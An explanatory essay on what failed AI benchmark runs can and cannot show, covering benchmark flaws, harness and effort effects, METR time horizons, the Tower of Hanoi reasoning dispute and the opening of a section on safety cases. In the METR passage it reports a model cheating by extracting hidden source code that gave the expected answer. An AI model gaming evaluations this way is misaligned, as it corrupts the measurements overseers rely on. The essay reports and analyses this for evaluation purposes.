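The rule of three gives no bound for future models. Nobody can sample them, and they are not random draws from the same population as today's models, since developers see where current models fail and train the next ones to do better. A forecast that future models will fail needs a reason that will still apply to them, such as a theorem about their design or the fact that their input lacks information the task requires.

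Repeated failure over several generations of models is weaker evidence that an ability is missing than it looks, because it can conceal progress. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 40 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 10,000 attempts, and one that gets each step right half the time completes it once in 1,024. Both will probably score zero in 100 attempts. At 80 per cent per step, a model succeeds about once in nine attempts, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Scores for the separate steps would have shown the improvement.

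A case that Firestone considered a real lack of competence shows the risk of generalising from a sample. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. People need six examples to learn one version of the task, but the best network was not significantly above chance on it after a million. Firestone checked for obstacles to performance and found none. The pictures were simple, the networks and the people had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can do similar tasks.

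Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers without loops, have a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations". Firestone more carefully limited his conclusion to the kind of network Kim and colleagues had tested. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) later reported that some networks first trained on large collections of images could learn the relation and apply it to new kinds of picture. Kim and colleagues could reply that so much training is hardly efficient. But the nine failures came from networks trained in one way, so they did not support a conclusion about every feedforward network.

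The later paper also shows how much the method of searching matters. A simple classifier trained on the output of one of the pretrained networks, CLIP ResNet-50, with the network itself left unchanged, did not generalise to any new kind of picture. Someone who had tried only this method would have reported another failure.

### When a failed search is strong evidence

The best way to measure a test's detection power is to try it on systems known to have the ability. If 30 out of 30 such systems pass, the rule of three puts the test's miss rate at no more than about 10 per cent. If a similar system then fails, the probability that it has the ability falls from, say, 50 per cent to 9 per cent or less. The similarity matters because what hinders a language model may not hinder a person, so human success on a test is a poor guide to its detection power for language models.

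A system can sometimes serve as its own comparison. In Xin's experiment with four boxes, Qwen3-14B succeeded with written steps, which shows that it could interpret the puzzle and that the scoring worked. Its failure without them is therefore good evidence that it could not answer immediately with the prompts Xin used. The failure is weaker evidence about other prompts, and it does not show whether further training would help.

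Failures also give stronger evidence that an ability is missing when the tests vary in prompt, format or research team than when one test is repeated. If a system is thought to have a 50 per cent chance of having an ability, failing a test with a detection power of 0.8 reduces that probability to 17 per cent. Failing a second test of the same power reduces it to just under 4 per cent if the tests' misses are independent, because both would miss the ability only 4 per cent of the time. If the tests always miss together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 17 per cent.

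The number of failures needed depends on the success rate in the claim. Five independent failures support the claim that a system succeeds less than half the time, because a system that succeeded half the time would fail five times in a row only 3 per cent of the time. The claim that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 failures, and no number of failures can establish that it will never succeed.

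## What a failed benchmark measures

When a model gets a benchmark question wrong, it may be unable to do the task, or there may be something wrong with the test. Concluding that it "cannot" do the task assumes all of the following:

1. The question has a solution, and the marking accepts every correct one.
2. The instructions mention everything that the marking requires.
3. The model has enough tokens, time and money to finish.
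4. The harness does not hold the model back. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies instructions, memory and tools and passes on its answers.
5. The questions are representative of the task in the claim.

If each of the five assumptions independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent.

### Correct answers marked wrong

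SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code, and has to fix the bug. It succeeds only if the new code passes tests that the model never sees. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark had reached a limit.

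OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests require details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a repair that does everything described there still fails if it uses another name.

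In another 26 problems, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, so 80.9 per cent was close to the practical maximum. OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent it found to be flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But as models improve, they solve the sound problems, and flawed ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the last few failures on an old benchmark are weak evidence of a limit on what models can do.

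Careful checking does not reliably prevent such flaws. Three experts reviewed every problem when OpenAI put the set together in 2024. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June which, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

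Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. New models may account for part of that increase. But where the old reference answer was wrong, a model could get credit only by giving the same wrong answer.

### Effort, time and money

ARC-AGI-3, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with how many people need. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published the model's scores with two harnesses and six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

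| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Testing Astra only at low effort with the Standard harness would have underestimated it by 45 percentage points. More effort does not always help, since Astra did better with none than with a little. Chance may explain some of the differences, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

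A spending cap can also lower a score. ARC Prize's testing policy allows at most $10,000 per run, but the cheapest of the twelve Astra runs cost $17,332. If ARC Prize had stopped the runs at the cap, the unfinished games would presumably have lowered the scores.

Some published scores come from models using more reasoning effort than customers can buy. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI changed its published score for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ExploitBench test from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

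### One model, two harnesses

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep for later moves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the record when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra scored 34 points higher with these features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort. Most of the points it lost with the Standard harness were therefore due to what it could carry over from one move to the next.

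OpenAI had already found this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3 per cent and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

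In March 2026 the news site The Decoder reported that the format in which models received the games did not limit their scores. That may have been true of the models at the time, but a similar conclusion about Sol would have been wrong. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that such settings matter a great deal.

### Which score describes the model

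ARC Prize argues that comparing models from different companies requires a standard harness. It also believes that a future AGI, or human-level AI, should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep. TNW adds that an assembled system scored the 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, but the like-for-like comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

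OpenAI defends the higher kind of score by arguing that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. A test without these features measures the model in a condition that few users would choose. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that the adapter is proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. TNW points out that any developer can use the features the adapter relies on. Both can be right, since the features are available to OpenAI's customers but do not work with other companies' models.

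The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts settings that are available to all users and that nobody developed for this test, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of its format. This rule is sensible because a harness can do part of the task itself. TNW mentions a harness built by Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to completing every level. If Nvidia's engineers built in what they knew about the games, some of the credit belongs to them.

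The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models through the same interface. But success by one permitted method is enough to refute a claim that a system cannot do a task, so the 99.9 per cent score refutes the claim that Astra cannot learn unfamiliar games of this kind. It does not refute the narrower claim that Astra cannot master them all with only its own notes. It also does not show that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is one. ARC Prize now reports both scores, each with the name of its harness.

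### Whether the questions represent the task

On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields, with an eight-hour limit per task. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law.

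These results do not show that AI cannot do 88 per cent of professional work. SemiAnalysis itself says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, so some of the failures reflect restrictions on the models rather than a lack of ability. Astra moves from third place to first if you exclude cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters intervened. The tasks also came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Such firms have a reason to look for tasks that models fail, so the tasks are a useful test of progress but a poor sample of ordinary work.

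Other benchmarks may instead overstate what models can do. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them. He cites data from OpenAI and Google to show that models do much worse on the messier work inside those companies.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. The significance of the second result depends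 on how many evaluations designed by people the same staff would have found useful.

### Three time horizons for one model

A test can also be unrepresentative because it has too few difficult tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which has the form

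*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),*

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is not an upper limit on what the model can do. If b = 1, it still succeeds a third of the time on tasks twice as long.

Suppose a test's ten longest tasks each take about 16 hours and a model completes eight. The 95 per cent interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If b is 1, these results alone are compatible with a time horizon anywhere from about 13 to 620 hours. If the model completes all ten, the results set no upper limit on its time horizon.

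In January 2026, METR introduced a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. In February, METR already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the limit of what it could measure. In September, METR ran what it called a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the larger set in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats such attempts:

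| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but cheating does not show that a model could not have solved the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks. It may also overestimate the model's ability if the model cheats mainly where it cannot find an honest solution. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

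### Memorised answers and other shortcuts

A model can score higher than its ability warrants by cheating or through contamination, which means that it saw the questions or answers in training. OpenAI noticed contamination on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for. The model's chain of thought showed that it knew about the parameter from information about a later release of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

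OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Remembering a problem does not prove that a model would have failed it otherwise, but OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen.

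SWE-bench Verified marked some correct repairs as failures and gave credit for some memorised ones. These errors do not reliably cancel out, because some models may have memorised more than others.

To limit contamination, ARC Prize uses private games for its official scores and requires AI companies not to retain the games. It also publishes other games for anyone to practise on, and compares scores on the two sets. If the gap between the scores narrows over time, the private games may have leaked.

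### Tests that make failure informative

The best evidence that a question is fair is that people have answered it correctly from the same information. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games, and people solved every game. The experts who checked SWE-bench Verified reviewed the problems, but an engineer who had tried to solve them from the descriptions alone would probably have run into the missing function name.

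People and models can face unequal conditions even when they use the same interface. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for both, but people remember their thinking between moves, whereas the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning. The human standard also depends on which people the researchers count. ARC Prize compares a model's actions with the median for players who completed the level, which leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, although people can solve all of them.

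Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one factor at a time. In ARC Prize's experiment, reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, which suggests Astra used the extra reasoning partly to recover what it had lost between moves. OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning, then added compaction, which raised the score further. But it published only the combined score, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

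Increasing the difficulty gradually also helps. If a model passes the easiest version, it can follow the instructions and the harness works for at least that version. But longer tasks may need more memory or more output, as Sol's games did, so researchers need to vary length separately from the complexity of the rules. The same issue arises in the dispute over the puzzles that Apple's researchers gave to reasoning models.

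An explanation for a failure is more convincing if it predicts which mistakes the model will make. If a model fails to follow the five cups because it uses only the last swap, it should still be right whenever no earlier swap moves the ball, however long the list is. If the ball starts at position 5 and the swaps are 1 with 3, 3 with 5, and 2 with 4, the model should answer 5, although the ball ends at 3. Mistakes that follow this pattern on new lists support the explanation, but if they are spread evenly over the wrong positions, the model is failing for some other reason.

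## A disputed case: reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely at simple puzzles once the puzzles became large enough. They suggested that such models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers took the paper as proof that language models cannot reason, and others blamed the test. Later experiments settled part of the dispute.

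### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi consists of three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can reach the third peg only when all the others are on the middle one. The player therefore moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(N) is the minimum number of moves, M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take 1,048,575.

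The solution is long, but each move is easy to work out. If you write a move's number in binary, you can find which disk to move from the position of the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Each disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so you also know where it goes.

### What Apple's researchers tested

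Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty and check every move with a simulator. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles.

- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
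- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write a long chain of thought with versions that do not. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt failed if it included any illegal move, but a solution did not have to be the shortest.

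On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero, even when the standard models could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Claude with thinking was almost perfect with five disks. Marcus writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it solved fewer than 80 per cent of the puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight.

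The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most were far from their token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this striking because following a method should take much less work than discovering one. But if the models already knew the method, supplying it would add nothing, and the test would show only that they failed to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues responded to this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries moves and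 backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

### Marcus's reading

Gary Marcus saw the results as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He concluded that language models are not a direct route to AI that could transform society for the good. He quoted Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, who told him that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", because they could not follow an algorithm even when they had it.

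Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that people fail for lack of memory, which is not a problem for computers, and that we build computers to be more reliable than we are. It is reasonable to expect that reliability from a product, but if failing with eight disks proved that a system cannot reason, it would prove the same about many people.

The River Crossing results partly support Marcus's explanation. Claude could list the 31 correct moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed the 11-move crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more pairs may be scarce on the web.

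### The objections

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Written largely by Claude Opus, it argued that the design of the experiments caused the failures.

One objection is about the length of the answer. Shojaee and colleagues asked for a complete list of moves, and Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
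|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks. But the limit does not explain a collapse at eight, as Lawsen acknowledges. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models write out the full list at every step of their reasoning, which would have capped them at six or seven disks. Lawsen dropped that assumption after readers pointed out that models do not do this. In the revised comment, Lawsen argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

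Lawsen's second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. For puzzles with four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats, which can take at most five pairs across. A model therefore scored zero on any puzzle with six or more pairs, whatever it wrote.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote one with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact score and calls the tests preliminary because there were too few trials. Even with more trials, a correct program would be weak evidence of reasoning, because textbook programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data. A correct program does show that the model could produce the method in a usable form.

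### Apple's reply

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. They maintained that this did not affect the main findings, because most models already failed with eight disks and with three pairs.

Their best evidence is the position of the first wrong move. With eight disks, it typically came at around move 40 of 255, or around move 50 according to another passage in the paper. By Lawsen's count, that is only 400 to 500 tokens into the list. A model that stops early to save space leaves a short list of correct moves, so neither the token limit nor a tendency to be brief explains these failures. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first mistake came as early as the fourth of 11 moves.

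They also defended the ban on tools, arguing that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The ban is legitimate, but it means the results support only claims about models without tools.

### Replications that changed the format

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether shorter answers would help. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, performance got worse from four disks on. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making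 progress.

This is good evidence against the output limit as the main cause. It doesn't show that the model lacked a plan, because solving the puzzle in short instalments still takes hundreds of correct moves in total.

The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat, which can take at most three pairs across. The models Apple tested had failed with that boat. Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes 197 crossings but needs only a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats, which take far fewer crossings but have few solutions, so a longer solution does not always mean a harder puzzle.

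In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues tested models that did not have to remember where the disks were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 made one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Their success rates collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Both models kept returning to earlier positions, and when they did so with eight disks, they continued as they had on an earlier visit about 40 per cent of the time.

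So losing track of the disks cannot be the only problem. But Su and colleagues connected only the standard versions of the models to the program, not the reasoning versions, and ran each test once. When the models wrote the whole solution at once, the reasoning versions did better than the standard ones, though they also collapsed by eight disks.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 2^N − 1 moves for N disks right with probability p^(2^N − 1). At 99.73 per cent accuracy per move, it solves eight disks about half the time, since 0.9973^255 is about 0.50. It solves ten disks about 6 per cent of the time, since 0.9973^1023 is about 0.06.

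Yann LeCun has made a general version of this argument in talks. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. Lawsen attributes this type of argument to a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and are never corrected. Reasoning models often correct themselves. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude typically explored wrong solutions first and reached the right one late in its chain of thought. An illegal move in the final list makes the whole answer fail only because their marking allows no corrections there.

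A constant error rate does not fit Apple's figures either. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first error would typically come at about the same point in all large puzzles, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, each move would have been right 98.3 per cent of the time. Only 58 per cent of attempts with five disks would then have succeeded, yet Claude's success rate there was close to 100 per cent. Each extra disk would roughly square the success rate, because it doubles the number of moves. A model that solves just under 80 per cent of puzzles with seven disks should therefore solve just under 64 per cent with eight, not almost none. These checks are rough because Shojaee and colleagues describe typical errors but do not list every attempt.

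Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

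*accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),*

where c measures the length of the task, here the number of moves. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate when both give 50 per cent for eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
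| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100 per cent for a while and then drops quickly. This looks like a collapse, although nothing in the model changes at that point. Claude's drop was even steeper. If a model solves 80 per cent of puzzles with seven disks, the formula predicts that it will solve 33 per cent with eight disks if q = 2, and 9 per cent if q = 6.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle, supplied the binary rule for choosing which disk to move, and labelled the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way the formula predicts. They conclude that accumulated random errors cause the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. The fit is good evidence for this, but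 other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed procedure.

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation, that models fail because they pick each token partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing with eight disks where it had previously succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but accumulated noise remains a possible explanation because the most probable token can also be wrong.

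### A million moves without an error

If uncorrected errors are the problem, correcting them should help. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

1. For each move, software sends the model a new request with the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
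2. The software discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
3. It collects further replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position on to the next request.

*LEAD* (2026), a paper that uses the same puzzle, explains why separate requests help: without the earlier moves in its context, the model cannot build on earlier errors. The vote then removes most of the remaining ones. If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

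*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).*

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is about 1 in 10^456. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. LeCun's formula still applies, but to the error rate after voting, which extra votes can make as small as necessary. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

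The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely independent. The first two replies were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced this problem. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one on even one move, voting would probably have selected the wrong answer.

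People supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the experiment tests execution, not planning. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and report only preliminary tests in which models divide up a task themselves. Still, the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, even though training data probably contains few positions with 20 disks. That counts against Marcus's explanation as it applies to single moves in this puzzle, though not necessarily as it applies to planning.

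### Tests of newer models

Newer models without tools have shown the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50 per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

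They argue that a system with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall in accuracy points to pattern matching. But they also note that in the Tower of Hanoi, even a constant error rate per move produces an abrupt fall, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. An abrupt fall therefore doesn't show whether a system follows an algorithm with occasional slips or has no algorithm.

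*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar fall on a different task for two leading models, from OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus series. At a depth of 127, each gave 3 correct answers out of 100. At 255, Sol gave one and Opus none, about the level of guessing. With tools to write and run code, accuracy rose to 88 per cent. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, found that GPT-5's overall accuracy on 44 kinds of algorithmic problem fell by 16.81 per cent without tools. Their benchmark leaves out any problem whose shortest answer would not fit within the model's token limit, so it avoids Lawsen's first objection.

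### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that the models Apple tested could not reliably list the moves for eight or more disks when they had no tools and were given the prompts that Shojaee and colleagues used. The claim needs those conditions. It also needs the word "reliably", because R1 sometimes solved eight disks, and because no success in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 per cent. Su and colleagues found the same collapse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

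The wider claim that reasoning models cannot solve such puzzles is false for River Crossing, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved cases of the type that the models Apple tested had failed. For the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence supports the claim that the accuracy of reasoning models without tools has so far fallen steeply beyond some number of moves, but no result establishes what that number will be for future models. The evidence also does not establish that these models do not reason, because a system can understand a method and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

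Nothing in the dispute supports the claim that no transformer can solve the Tower of Hanoi. The binary rule gives each move directly from its number using arithmetic in TC0, so the circuit bounds on a single pass do not rule this out. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any program.

Marcus's more modest conclusion, that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, is well supported for this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues' system needed more than three million replies from a language model to produce a list of moves that a few lines of code can print almost immediately.

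## Ruling out a dangerous ability in a safety assessment

Before an AI company releases a model, it may have to show that the model cannot help anyone do serious harm. For this it needs only a bounded claim, which covers one model, one kind of harm, the resources of a likely attacker, and the period until the next assessment. An example is "Until the next review, this model will not enable someone with $10,000, six months and no security training to break into the control systems of a power station." Public institutes that test models need claims of the same form, because officials who read that a model is safe have to know which attackers and harms the testers considered.

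The claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until they retire it.

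*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system could cause one but is trustworthy, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for the models of that time using the first argument, inability. It breaks the argument down into red lines, abilities the model must not have.

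### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Some of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body.

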